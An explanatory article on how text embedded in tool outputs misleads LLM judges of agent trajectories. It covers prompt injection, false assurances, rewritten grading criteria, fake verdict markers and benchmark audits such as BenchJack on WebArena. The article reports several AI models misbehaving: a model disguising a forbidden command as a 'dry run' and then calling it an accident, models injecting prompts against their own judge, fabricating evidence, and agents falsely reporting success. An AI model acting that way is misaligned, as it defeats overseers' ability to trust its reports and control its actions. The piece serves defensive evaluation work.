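# How text inside tool outputs can mislead AI judges of agent trajectories

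## What a trajectory judge reads, and why tool outputs are a problem

A trajectory judge is a language model that reads the record of what an AI agent did and returns a verdict, usually on whether the agent completed its task. Researchers and companies use these judges largely because paying people to read the records is expensive, as *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, points out. The records are full of web pages, files and program output that came from outside the agent. Some of that material can lead the judge to a verdict that doesn't match what the agent did.

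### Agents and their records

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a browser, a file system or a program that sends email. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The model receives the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, then either calls a tool or writes its final answer. If it calls a tool, the tool acts on the outside world and returns a result, such as a web page or an error message. This result is the tool output, which papers on agents also call an observation. The agent's software adds it to the text that the model reads before its next move, and the loop repeats until the model treats the task as complete.

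The trajectory is the step-by-step record of the run. Write g for the task, and o, r and a for the observation, the reasoning and the action at each step:

τ = (g; o₁, r₁, a₁; o₂, r₂, a₂; … ; oₙ, rₙ, aₙ)

The first observation, o₁, is whatever the agent sees at the start. Every later observation is the tool output from the previous action, and the last action, aₙ, is the final reply to the user. Researchers differ in what they include in a trajectory. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, write it as alternating screenshots and actions and keep the goal separate. For each step of a phone agent's run, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, store a screenshot, the action, the agent's reasoning and a structured list of what was on the screen. Trajectories can also be very long. The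 judge in *OSWorld-Pro* had to process up to hundreds of screenshots in a single request.

A short run is enough to show the problem. A user asks an agent to book a hotel room for two nights for under 300 euros, and the run goes like this:

| Step | Observation | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A hotel search form | The total for both nights must stay under 300 euros | Searches for the dates |
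| 2 | A list of rooms, one of them at 280 euros for the stay | This room fits the budget | Selects it and submits the user's card |
| 3 | A message that the bank declined the card | The booking may have gone through anyway | Opens another page to check |
| 4 | A page stating that the reservation is confirmed and all checks passed | The task is complete | Tells the user that the room is booked |

The hotel's database holds no reservation, and no money has left the user's account. This end state, the actual condition of the environment after the run, does not appear in τ. The trajectory contains only observations of the environment, and the observation at step 4 is false.

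*RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist misleading tool outputs, defines success solely by whether a check of the environment's final state shows that the agent fulfilled the request. By that standard, the hotel run failed, regardless of what the page displayed or what the agent told the user.

### From trajectory to verdict

In its simplest form, a judge is a function J that takes a trajectory and returns pass or fail. Rosset and colleagues similarly define their verifier as a function that takes a goal and a trajectory and returns a score, but they argue that one bit is too little. Their system returns a process score between 0 and 1 for how well the agent worked, a yes-or-no outcome for whether the user got what they wanted, and a diagnosis of what went wrong. An agent can earn full process credit and still fail on outcome, for example if it finds the right product but then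 hits a login wall.

A basic judge is easy to build. One prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of judges for agents, consists of the task instruction, the trajectory pasted under a heading, a few guidelines about being neutral and looking for errors, and a request for a true-or-false verdict in a fixed format. The judge therefore receives its own instructions and the material it has to assess as one continuous text, separated only by headings.

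Judges often see only part of the trajectory. That part is the judge's view, v(τ), so the verdict is strictly J(v(τ)). In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), the judge receives the task, the agent's actions and reasoning, the web addresses it visited, a text outline of the final page, and the first and last screenshots. For the hotel run, that view would include the confirmation page twice, as a text outline and as a screenshot. The judge would see the bank's refusal at step 3 only if the agent had mentioned it in its reasoning.

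Trajectory judges have three main uses, and a wrong pass does different damage in each.

Benchmarks use trajectory judges to score agents. The alternative is a program that checks the end state, for example by querying the hotel's database, but Wang and colleagues note that someone has to write such a program for every task and that the approach is hard to extend to new apps. A judge needs only the record of what the agent did. If it passes failed bookings, the agent's published success rate is too high, and if it passes them more often for some agents than for others, the ranking is also wrong.

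Developers also use judges to supply rewards in reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts tasks and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent this way. If a judge passed the hotel run, it would reward the agent for carrying on after a declined payment and accepting the first reassuring page it found.

The remaining use is reviewing agents already working for real customers. Microsoft's documentation page *Agent evaluators* describes ready-made judges that read an agent's messages and return pass or fail, including one that judges whether the agent completed the task. In June, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview feature that automatically runs evaluations on a sample of production records. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a comparable service, which its *Evaluate agent performance with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations*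 presents as a check on quality before and after deployment. If a judge wrongly passes the failed booking at this stage, nobody looks at it until the traveller arrives at the hotel.

### Orders and false facts

Embedded text is text inside a tool output that leads the judge to a verdict that doesn't match what the agent did. The definition applies regardless of who wrote the text or why, so it covers misleading text on a hotel's badly designed web page as well as deliberate tricks. There are two kinds of embedded text.

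The better known is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions embedded in material it was only supposed to read. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) traces the weakness to models being unable to reliably distinguish instructions that have authority from content that doesn't. An injection is direct when an attacker types the instructions into a chat, and indirect when a model reads them in a web page, document, email or tool response. Trajectory judges are exposed to the indirect form. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why the weakness is hard to remove. An ordinary program has separate channels for different kinds of input, while a language model has a single context that holds the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's web page. Developers put markers between them, but the model still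 processes everything as one sequence, and text from a low-trust source can imitate text from a high-trust one. In the hotel case, the page at step 4 might contain a sentence telling whatever system evaluates the run to record a success.

The actual hotel page makes a false assurance, an untrue statement that something succeeded, was checked or is safe, but it gives no such order. A judge that passes the run because of this page is still doing the job its developer gave it, but with bad evidence. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), a study of safety training for agents, also lists misinformation (false, outdated or unreliable claims) as a separate category of attack from injected instructions.

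Choi and colleagues give the distinction a formal shape. In slightly simplified notation, a model M receives instructions I, trusted data T and untrusted data U. Trusted data is what the tool itself generates, such as the sender field of an email. Untrusted data is what outsiders can write, such as the email's body. An attacker adds some text A to the untrusted part. When A works as an order, the model behaves almost as if A had been in its instructions:

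M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U)

The attack that their paper introduces leaves the instructions alone. There the model behaves as if A were trusted data:

M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U)

For a judge, this second formula would describe text on a web page that passes for a record from the hotel's own booking system. A plain false assurance can mislead the judge even when it is recognizably part of U, because the judge relies on U for its facts.

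The distinction between instructions and facts matters for defence. An agent cannot ignore every instruction in a tool output, since some are part of the task. *RAISED* gives the example of a page asking the user to enter a code sent to their inbox. A judge has to understand such an instruction to assess whether the agent was right to follow it, but never has to carry it out. "Obey nothing in the tool outputs" is therefore at least a coherent rule for a judge, even if models do not follow it reliably. No such rule exists for facts, because taking facts from tool outputs is most of a judge's job. Choi and colleagues make the related point that defences which separate instructions from data do nothing about falsehoods within the data.

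The two kinds can overlap. "All checks passed" is a statement in form, but it also gives the judge a conclusion about the question it has to decide.

Orders and false facts both lead the judge to pass runs it should fail, and the same three rates measure both. Suppose a tester has 100 failed hotel runs without any misleading text, and the judge passes 8 of them. The tester then adds the false confirmation page to all 100. The judge still passes those 8, and now also passes 23 of the other 92.

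- The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that the judge passes: 8% before the page goes in.
- The flip rate is the share of failed runs, among those the judge first marked correctly, that it passes once the page is there: 23 of 92, or 25%.
- The attack success rate is the share of test items on which the text obtains the verdict its author wanted: 31 of 100, or 31%, if the author wanted a pass.

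The last figure is higher than the flip rate because it includes the 8 runs that the judge would have passed anyway. It also depends on what whoever wrote the text in the tool output wants. A rival hotel might want successful bookings marked as failures, in which case the tester would have to start from successful runs.

### Why the judge can neither ignore the page nor simply believe it

A judge that disregarded what web pages state about success would be nearly useless. When a booking goes through, a page with the words "your booking is confirmed" is normally the best evidence in the trajectory, and certainly better than the agent's own claim of success.

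Agents often report success they have not achieved. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this false success, a mismatch between the agent's claim of completion and the state of the environment. In one booking run in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the agent announced a confirmation without having captured the page that would have shown it, then created two real calendar events with the flights marked as confirmed. The documentation for Microsoft's judges contains a milder case, in a sample transcript meant only to illustrate the message format. The agent searches for a flight, receives a flight number and a time, and tells the user it has booked the flight, although no step in the transcript books anything.

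The usual remedy is to rank tool outputs above the agent's account. The data leakage study recommends judging a run by the state the tools observed and what the agent left behind, not only by the agent's narration. Rosset and colleagues' verifier similarly ranks evidence from screenshots above the agent's claims. This rule helps when an agent makes things up, but it misleads the judge in the hotel run, because the false statement is in the tool output and the agent accurately reported what the page displayed.

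Tool outputs can mislead a judge even when nobody is lying. *Agent World Model* (2026), a project that generates artificial environments for training agents, describes a run in which an error led the agent to create a duplicate calendar event and then add a session to the wrong one. Each of those tool calls succeeded, so a judge reading only the record could easily have passed the run, even though the event the user cared about had not changed. In another run from the same paper, the database looked identical before and after, so a strict check by code alone would have reported a failure. The trajectory was needed to show that the agent had completed the task.

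Wang, Li and colleagues found that many defences for agents look effective on existing benchmarks because they suppress what the environment returns, but then fail on tasks where the agent needs that information to decide what to do. A judge always needs that information to evaluate what the agent did.

The value of a confirmation page as evidence depends on who could have put it there. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 booking runs succeed, and that on an ordinary website a confirmation page appears in 95% of the successful runs and 1% of the failed ones. That makes 570 true confirmations and 4 false ones, so when the page appears, a judge that trusts it is right more than 99% of the time. Now suppose that somebody with an interest in the verdict can make a page with identical wording appear in half of the failed runs. There are then 200 false confirmations alongside the 570 true ones, and the same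 judge is right only 74% of the time.

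## Working out who could have written each part of a transcript

Because the value of a page as evidence depends on its author, anyone who wants to protect a judge can start with a few typical trajectories and mark, for each stretch of text, who could have written it and what they gain from the verdict. For the hotel run, the result might look like this:

| Part of the trajectory | Who could have written it | What they gain from the verdict |
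|---|---|---|
| The request | The user | Nothing from a wrong verdict |
| Step 1: search form | The booking site | Nothing |
| Step 2: list of rooms | The site (prices), hotels (descriptions), guests (reviews) | Usually nothing, though hotels want AI systems to favour them |
| Step 3: declined card | The bank, through the booking site | Nothing |
| Step 4: confirmation page | Whoever controls the page the agent opened, possibly the agent itself | The site may want a good record with AI agents; the agent gets a pass |
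| Web addresses and error codes | The software that runs the agent | Nothing |
| Reasoning and final reply | The agent | A pass, which is its reward if it is in training |

The table gives the judge's builder a reason to treat steps 3 and 4 differently. Neither the bank nor the site gains anything by reporting a refusal that didn't happen, but the author of the confirmation is unknown. The web address narrows down who could have written it. If the page belongs to the booking site, it is fairly good evidence, although the refusal still needs an explanation. If the agent could have edited the page, it is no better evidence than the agent's own claim.

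One tool output can have several authors, as the list of rooms does. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 12,075 instructions to AI systems found in a large archive of public web pages, sorted by who put them there. Site operators placed 80.6% of them, people posting things like job adverts on someone else's site placed 17.6%, and commenters and other users placed 1.8%. A builder who marks the whole page as the site's own text would overlook the last two groups.

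### Outsiders

Most of the outsiders who write web pages, emails and software packages don't know the judge exists, but their text can still end up in its input.

In April 2026, Google described a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Software looked for well-known phrases, a Gemini model classified the purpose of the text, and people checked the results. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses or keep AI systems away, and a smaller number of attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no overall count, so the rise may have started from a small base. Google rated most of the attempts as unsophisticated. The security company Forcepoint reported similar findings the same week. According to Help Net Security's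 *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint found a page containing a complete PayPal transaction for an agent to carry out.

Khodayari and colleagues covered 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the archive's October 2025 snapshot, and found instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Adding two other sources brought the total to 15,387 instructions. More than half of these were meant to disrupt AI systems, typically by calling for random or endless output, and only 502 called for a positive review. A judge that obeyed one of the disruptive instructions would probably return something unreadable rather than a pass.

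Both searches started from phrases typical of commands. A page that falsely reports a successful booking contains no such phrase, so neither search could have counted it.

Software packages bring text into the trajectory more directly, because an agent runs them and reads their output. *A Java library just tried to trick AI coding agents*, by Jacobs, describes a release of the testing library jqwik whose output told AI agents to delete their jqwik tests and code. The library's developer had added the line to protest AI coding. Another developer, who discovered it, reported that Claude had noticed and ignored the instruction.

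### How hidden text reaches the model

People watching jqwik run in a terminal saw nothing unusual, because the library printed the instruction with control codes that made the terminal hide it. An agent reads the raw output, which still contains the instruction.

A browser applies styling rules that determine the size, colour and visibility of each piece of text on a web page. The text extractors that prepare pages for language models usually skip that step and collect the words from the page's source. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested this with a fake council page about bin collections that contained six planted instructions. The extractor dropped two of them, one in a source-code comment and one in an image description. The other four reached the model as ordinary text: one in a block that browsers don't display, one in white on white, one in a single-pixel element,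 and one in plain view. One of the six instructions was to tell the user that a £52 subscription was free. The agents gave the correct price and reported the instructions they received as untrusted, but the test covered only one page and one person's system.

PDFs have the same weakness. A PDF stores characters along with their size, colour and position, and a parser can copy the characters without checking whether they are visible.

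Instructions embedded in web pages are usually hidden from view. About 70% of those that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments and the page's technical headers. Another 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers loaded those pages, 2,703 of these instructions were present but hidden, only 236 were visible, and most of the rest had disappeared since the original crawl.

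Extraction also removes the signs that text was hidden. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 of these instructions, with each page in four formats. The models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text and 1.1% of runs on the HTML source, which shows where the text was placed. That comparison favors HTML because 20.3% of the HTML runs ended in errors, mainly because the pages were too long for some models. A structured snapshot of the displayed page is a fairer comparison, since only 3.5% of those runs ended in errors, and the models again followed 1.1% of the instructions.

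When somebody disputes a verdict, whoever reviews it needs the extracted text that the judge read, because the page in a browser is a different document. Ideally, they also have an image of the page to compare with the text. Words that appear only in the extracted text deserve a closer look. This comparison can't expose the false statement on the hotel's confirmation page, because that statement is visible on the page.

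### People writing for an automated reviewer

Some outsiders do write for a model that will assess their text. These cases are closer to the problem judges face, and several are well documented.

In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) then found 18 such papers on the preprint site arXiv, with the instructions in white or microscopic type. Most of the instructions were only demands for a favourable review or acceptance. Three included an outline for the whole review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin points out that 18 is a minimum, because authors could have removed the hidden text before posting their papers publicly.

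It is less clear whether these instructions worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of them and found that the model gave the paper a very high rating even without it, so a flip rate would not count this case. Search Engine Journal reports much stronger results from a July 2026 study of ChatGPT and Gemini, in which Torrielli and colleagues steered reviews in a positive direction more than 98% of the time. Differences between models may explain part of the disagreement. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a September 2026 overview, describes some reviewer models as highly vulnerable and others as considerably more resistant.

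The largest count comes from job applications. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged 2,030, about 1%, for hidden text meant to influence screening. The true number could be higher or lower, though the researchers call theirs a conservative lower bound. They estimate that 86% of their detector's flags are correct, which would leave about 1,750 genuine cases. They also found no hidden text in 100 résumés that two detectors had cleared, but a sample that small could easily miss a rate of 1%.

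In more than 90% of the flagged résumés, the hidden text contained no instructions, only lists of skills, work experience or phrases from job descriptions. Some of these résumés date from 2019, before screening with language models was common, so the applicants were probably targeting older keyword software. Zhang and colleagues didn't establish whether the hidden claims were false, but the pattern suggests that guarding a judge only against instructions is not enough. The researchers also tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of them manipulated. Two of the detectors caught 7 and 5 of the 100. The third caught 87 but flagged almost every résumé in the set.

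In a Connecticut court case, a man suing a weight-loss surgery group without a lawyer filed a motion on 24 July 2026 with instructions in three-point white type telling any AI model to agree with him. Koebler (2026) reports in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* that the court noticed too much white space in the filing. The judge sanctioned him on 6 August in a 14-page decision. The court doesn't use AI to process documents, so the case is evidence that people try this, not that it works. The man called his filing an audit of the court's systems, much as one author of a paper with hidden instructions had defended them as a trap for lazy reviewers. Lin rejects the trap defence because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. For someone building an AI judge, the motive matters less than the fact that the writer stood to gain from the result.

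Two other cases combine an order with a false assurance. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advert for "military glasses" with hidden text on its page aimed at an AI ad reviewer. The text posed as new system instructions and stated that a compliance team had already validated the advert. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such text had fooled a working ad reviewer. The Hacker News (2025) reported on a malicious software package containing text that instructed AI security scanners to forget what they knew and assured them that the code was legitimate and had passed internal testing. People had downloaded the package 18,988 times.

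All of these reviewers assess a document from one interested party, while a trajectory judge assesses an agent's conduct using text from many authors, most of whom have no stake in the result. We therefore can't assume that the success rates for paper reviewers also apply to judges.

### Harmless text that resembles a verdict

Some text can mislead a judge even though its author wasn't trying to influence any AI system. A software manual may show the output of a successful installation, and a log file may still contain "all tests passed" from last week's run. If the agent opens either one just before its final reply, a careless judge could mistake that text for the result of the agent's own work.

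Harmless text can also look like an attack. Google found that most matches in a simple search for injected instructions came from harmless material, such as research papers and security articles about prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 15,387 of their 31,206 matches. Unit 42's report opens with an instruction to AI models, a notice asking agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them, which is there to protect the reader. A judge assessing an agent that researched prompt injection would see plenty of this material, and none of it would be a reason to fail the run.

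The authorship table helps in both situations. A log from last week cannot be evidence of what the agent did today, however it is worded. A security company that published an article has no stake in the verdict on the agent that read it.

### Builders of test environments

In a test, the people who build the environment may write most of what the agent reads, and they sometimes plant attacks in it. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 40 tasks for command-line agents and placed malicious instructions in file names, file contents, settings, archives and terminal output. An LLM judge then read the trajectories to decide whether each attack had succeeded. Under its instructions, an agent that only notices or quotes the planted text has not been compromised.

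That judge regularly reads text designed to manipulate a model. It counted 19.6% of attacks as successful on average, against 15.4% for programs that checked for concrete traces such as modified files. The gap doesn't show which was wrong, or whether the planted text influenced the judge. Test builders have the advantage of knowing what they planted. Nguyen and colleagues label every observation with the type of source it came from, and distinguish text placed in advance from text that appears only while the agent is working.

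Sometimes a model writes the environment as the test proceeds. Anthropic audited Claude Mythos Preview in 2,300 sessions in which an investigator model could invent tools and simulate their results. A separate judge model scored Mythos Preview's behavior. If the investigator writes that a payment went through, there may be no actual payment system. The judge can still assess how the agent responded, but it has no end state to check.

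Builders normally want an accurate verdict, but a company testing its own model also benefits from a good score, which is a reason to let outsiders inspect the test.

### The agent itself

The agent's reasoning and final reply are easy to recognize as its own work, but text it wrote can also appear in tool outputs. For example, an agent may write a report and later open it, or run a program that prints text the agent chose. A judge that gives tool outputs more weight than the agent's claims would then give the same claim more weight just because it appeared in a tool output.

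Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an earlier version of the model that was restricted to read-only actions but needed information it could get only by posting a comment on GitHub. The model wrote a command that would have posted the comment, discarded the normal response and printed a message calling it a dry run. The system denied the command, and the model then claimed it had been an accident. If the command had succeeded, the tool output would have contained only the false message, and a judge would have had to read the command as well to discover that it was false.

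The same document contains the most direct evidence that an agent may target its judge. An earlier version of the model was working on a coding task and knew that an LLM judge would accept or reject its submission. After the judge rejected it several times, partly for good reasons and partly because of an error in the surrounding software, the model tried a simple prompt injection on the judge and called it a prompt injection in its own reasoning. Anthropic counted fewer than ten such cases during early internal use, and its automated monitoring found none in the final model. Anthropic considers this attempt very unlikely to fool most models. The cases show that an agent can do this without anyone asking it to, but not how often such attempts succeed, and Anthropic doesn't specify whether the injected text was in a tool output or in the submission itself.

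An agent can also create misleading evidence without writing a false sentence. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview tasks that were impossible as stated, such as tagging a nonexistent entry in a project's issue tracker. The model sometimes created the entry and then tagged it. The final page would show a real entry with a real tag, and a judge would have to see the earlier steps to know that the agent had made both. Earlier versions of the model, when asked to find security flaws in software, occasionally inserted flaws and presented them as if they had always been there.

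To mark this kind of text correctly, the software around the agent has to record what the agent wrote. Nguyen and colleagues track which objects the agent reads, writes and executes. A builder can use such a record to label a file as the agent's own when it reappears twenty steps later, and to do the same for the output of any program the agent wrote or changed.

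## Text that tells the judge what verdict to give

The simplest text that someone with a stake in the verdict can write is an instruction to record the run as a success. A trajectory judge reads that instruction, unlike a program that checks the hotel's database. Whether the judge follows the instruction depends on how the surrounding software assembles the judge's input and on what the model learned in training.

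### How a sentence on a page becomes an order

Most judge prompts, like the one in *AJ-Bench*, are templates with a gap for the trajectory. In the template from *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools safely, notes and a required answer format follow the gap, so the judge's instructions come both before and after the trajectory.

The model reads the result as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Write c₁ for the part of the template before the gap, c₂ for the part after it, and v(τ) for the judge's view. The model then estimates

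P(pass | c₁ + v(τ) + c₂)

This calculation does not restrict v(τ) to evidence. Any token in v(τ) can raise the probability of a pass, whether the model treats it as a fact about the run or as an instruction. A run that already looks half successful presumably needs a smaller increase to pass than an obvious failure does.

Chat models learn to tell sources of text apart by training on text with role tags, which mark a passage as coming from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examined how models represent these roles internally, putting identical neutral text inside five different tags and building probes, which read a model's internal activity, to detect which role the model assigned to a passage. When the tag and the writing style disagreed, the assigned role followed the style. The model treats a passage that sounds like a privileged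 speaker as coming from that speaker and gives it the corresponding authority. The passage's position in the text, or a plain statement about who is talking, can have the same effect. If a template pastes the trajectory into an ordinary message, the tool outputs don't have their own tag, so the judge has little besides style and headings to identify them.

*ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of judges that monitor security-testing agents, defines a judge's prompt-injection surface as the fraction of its input that an attacker may control. If tool outputs make up 15,000 words of a 20,000-word prompt, the surface is 75%, or more if the builder also counts the agent's reasoning as text an attacker may control.

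Some developers now address the problem in the judge's instructions. The verifier prompt in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) marks everything in the evidence block as untrusted, including text labelled as a system message or as the user's original request. The verifier must treat any instruction there only as evidence of what the agent saw.

### Four forms of order

A direct order tells the judge which verdict to give. Most of the hidden instructions that Lin found in scientific papers were of this kind. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Easily Fooled?*, tested such orders with very easy questions. They made PDFs containing sums such as 1 + 2 and added a line telling the model to skip the question and give a particular answer. GPT-4o correctly marked "1 + 2 = 3" as true without the line, but marked it false when the line told it to, whether the text was black or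 white. In a small check with screenshots of two of the PDFs, none of the six models could read the white text. A judge that works from screenshots may therefore miss white-on-white orders, though it would still read visible ones.

Text can also claim authority by posing as a message from the benchmark's operator, the judge's developer or a compliance team. The scam advert that Unit 42 found did this by claiming to be new system instructions. Research on role confusion suggests this might work because the model identifies who is speaking partly by how the text sounds, which anyone can imitate.

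Text in a tool output can also rewrite the grading criteria, which leaves the verdict to the judge but changes what counts as success. The hotel page could state that, for evaluation purposes, a booking is complete once the agent has submitted a card. A judge could apply this rule carefully to accurate facts and pass the run. Such text is hard to forbid because trajectories also contain genuine rules that the judge needs. For example, to check whether an agent refunded the right amount, the judge needs the shop's refund policy, which appears in a tool output. A workable policy is for the judge to accept rules about refunds or bookings from tool outputs, but never rules about how to grade the agent.

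In the remaining form, text in a tool output can imitate the marker that ends the trajectory, so that the words after it seem to belong to the judge's template. It can also imitate a finished assessment, including the verdict, as if the judge had already decided.

Text that imitates a verdict can mislead the judge, and it can also cause the program that reads the judge's reply to record the wrong score. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) used a standard program that looks for a score from 1 to 10 and takes the first bracketed number it finds. If the judge repeats a top score from the material while discussing it, the program records that score, even if the judge concludes that the answer deserves a 1. When the researchers changed the program to take the last number, the attacks' success rate often fell sharply. Anyone who runs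 a judge can check in a few minutes whether their program takes the first number.

These forms often appear together. When the judge had to mark an answer correct or incorrect, the texts that Gros and Gleave found effective typically repeated the desired verdict, then claimed either authority or earlier verification. The claim of verification is a false assurance, so it can influence even a judge that doesn't follow instructions in the text.

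### Why a judge is a different target from an agent

An agent that obeys an injected order usually has to do something its user never asked for. If the hotel page told the agent to email the user's card number to a stranger, the trajectory would contain an email unrelated to booking a room, and a rule limiting the agent to booking tools would block it. A judge that obeys an injected order returns "pass", which is one of its two allowed answers, so a similar limit on its outputs would not stop it.

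The overall pass rate doesn't reveal much either. Suppose a judge assesses 1,000 runs, 600 of them successful, and embedded orders cause it to pass 20 of the 400 failures. The pass rate rises from 60% to 62%. A pass rate on 1,000 runs typically varies by about 1.5 points by chance, so the increase would probably go unnoticed.

If this argument is right, defences that watch for off-task behaviour should do badly against attacks that stay within the task. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such attacks, which they call task tampering. In each of their 90 cases, planted text is meant to change a decision that the agent has to make anyway. One agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The order record supports a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence calls for $1,074.99. The agent uses the same refund tool for either amount.

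Across five models, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time with no defence and 15.4% with Progent, a defence that restricts which tools the agent may use and how. In a closer look at two models, Progent and a similar defence blocked at most 9.7% of the harmful tool calls. This part of the evidence carries over well to judges, because a judge's only action is its verdict and a rule about permitted actions would have nothing to block.

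The same experiment is less supportive when it comes to orders in particular. Zhang and colleagues wrote up to six kinds of text for each case, all aimed at the same harmful outcome. Three of them matter most here:

| What the planted text does | Nearest equivalent for a judge | Success with no defence | Success after a filter removes suspect text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent what outcome to pursue | Direct order | 15.0% | 2.4% |
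| States a false rule for the decision | Rewritten criteria | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Makes a false claim about the current state | False assurance | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The filter and the agents were both best at recognizing orders. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted text about what outcome to pursue, it explicitly identified manipulation 69.2% of the time. It did so least often for false claims about the state of things or the meaning of what it saw. An order to a judge may therefore not show in the verdict but still be easy to spot in the tool output. Rewritten criteria are more worrying than orders because they were the most effective of all six kinds when no defense was in place.

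All of these attacks stay within the task, so the experiment can't show whether that makes an injected order more effective. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares orders that stay within the task with orders that don't. In its example, an assistant is writing an announcement for a workshop at 10 a.m. One injected order is to print an unrelated word instead of the announcement, and another is to write the announcement with the time changed to 11 a.m.

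All seven models tested were more likely to follow orders to give a wrong answer than orders to do something unrelated. With three attempts per item, the gap on language tasks ranged from 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points. For Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, unrelated orders succeeded on only 3.2% of items, while orders to give a wrong answer succeeded on 36.7%. The model that wrote the wrong-answer orders had seen a correct answer to each task, which may have helped it, so the gap may not be entirely due to the orders being related to the task. Even so, a builder shouldn't choose a judge model based on its score on tests that inject unrelated orders.

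Neither experiment used judges, which are probably easier targets. The attacker in the task-tampering experiment doesn't know exactly what the user will ask, and can't be sure that the agent will ever reach the decision the text is meant to change. A judge always reaches a verdict, so one fixed text can suit any run. But the defender also knows that the text has to be about the verdict, and a hotel's web page, for example, has little reason to discuss how to evaluate an AI agent.

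### The BenchJack audit and WebArena's judge

Published benchmarks have left their judges vulnerable to injected instructions. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to find ways of scoring on a benchmark without doing its tasks. The paper audits ten popular agent benchmarks and reports 219 flaws in eight categories, one of which is prompt injection against an LLM judge.

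Of the ten audited benchmarks, only WebArena, a set of 812 web tasks, was listed as using an LLM judge. The others relied on tests and scripts. BenchJack's built-in instructions also give CAR-bench as an example of a benchmark that inserts agent text into its judge's prompt, but the audit did not cover CAR-bench.

WebArena uses its judge to compare the agent's answer with a reference answer, and to compare the agent's explanation of why a task is impossible with the real reason. In both cases, the software copied the agent's text word for word into the judge's prompt with no markers around it, and a single reply from the judge could decide the result of the whole task. Wang and colleagues illustrate the flaw with an answer written to look like guidance for the judge, with an appeal to the rubric and a request to be marked correct.

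In the audit, BenchJack's exploit passed all 812 WebArena tasks by copying reference answers and replacing the judge's model. The agent's browser could open local files, including those that held the answers. For tasks with a judge, the exploit replaced the language model with a stand-in that served both the agent and the judge and returned the passing reply whenever WebArena requested a verdict. The audit therefore did not show that injected text inflates scores. Wang and colleagues rank judge injection among their less severe categories, and they note that some flaws depend heavily on which model does the grading.

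They also patched the judge. The new version limits the agent's text to 2 kilobytes, puts tags around it, deletes any closing tags inside it and requires a marked line with the final verdict. The software still accepts that line anywhere in the judge's reply, so an imitation of it could still be accepted. After this patch, BenchJack could still pass 52 tasks, all through loose text matching without a judge. The audit gives no figure for how well either version of the judge resists a written order.

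The text was the agent's final answer, so the flaw mainly concerns agents that try to manipulate their own judge. Text from a web page could also end up in the final answer. If a task asked the agent to quote a product review, and the review contained an instruction to the judge, an honest agent would include that instruction in its answer.

### How well judges resist

Attacks on judges that assess single answers date back to at least 2024, and *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. JudgeDeceiver used a model's gradients, the signals that guide training, to search for a string that made the judge choose one answer regardless of the alternatives. Raina and colleagues studied universal attacks, which are short phrases that work on a judge whatever text they accompany. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2025)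 reported high win rates for "null models", which give the same reply to every question. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of 25% to 46% against the older models GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and higher rates against the small open model Gemma 3 4B.

Gros and Gleave tested models that were current in spring 2026. An attacking model wrote a text, learned how often it had fooled the judge on 20 items, read a few of the judge's replies and tried again, for seven rounds. The researchers ran 18 of these searches for each combination of judge, task and prompt, then tried the best text from each search on 60 new items. The same text had to work on every item. These are the average success rates when the software put everything into one ordinary message:

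| Judge | Marks a maths answer correct | Gives a reply at least 5 out of 10 | Prefers the text to a real answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 16% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71% | 21% | 9% |
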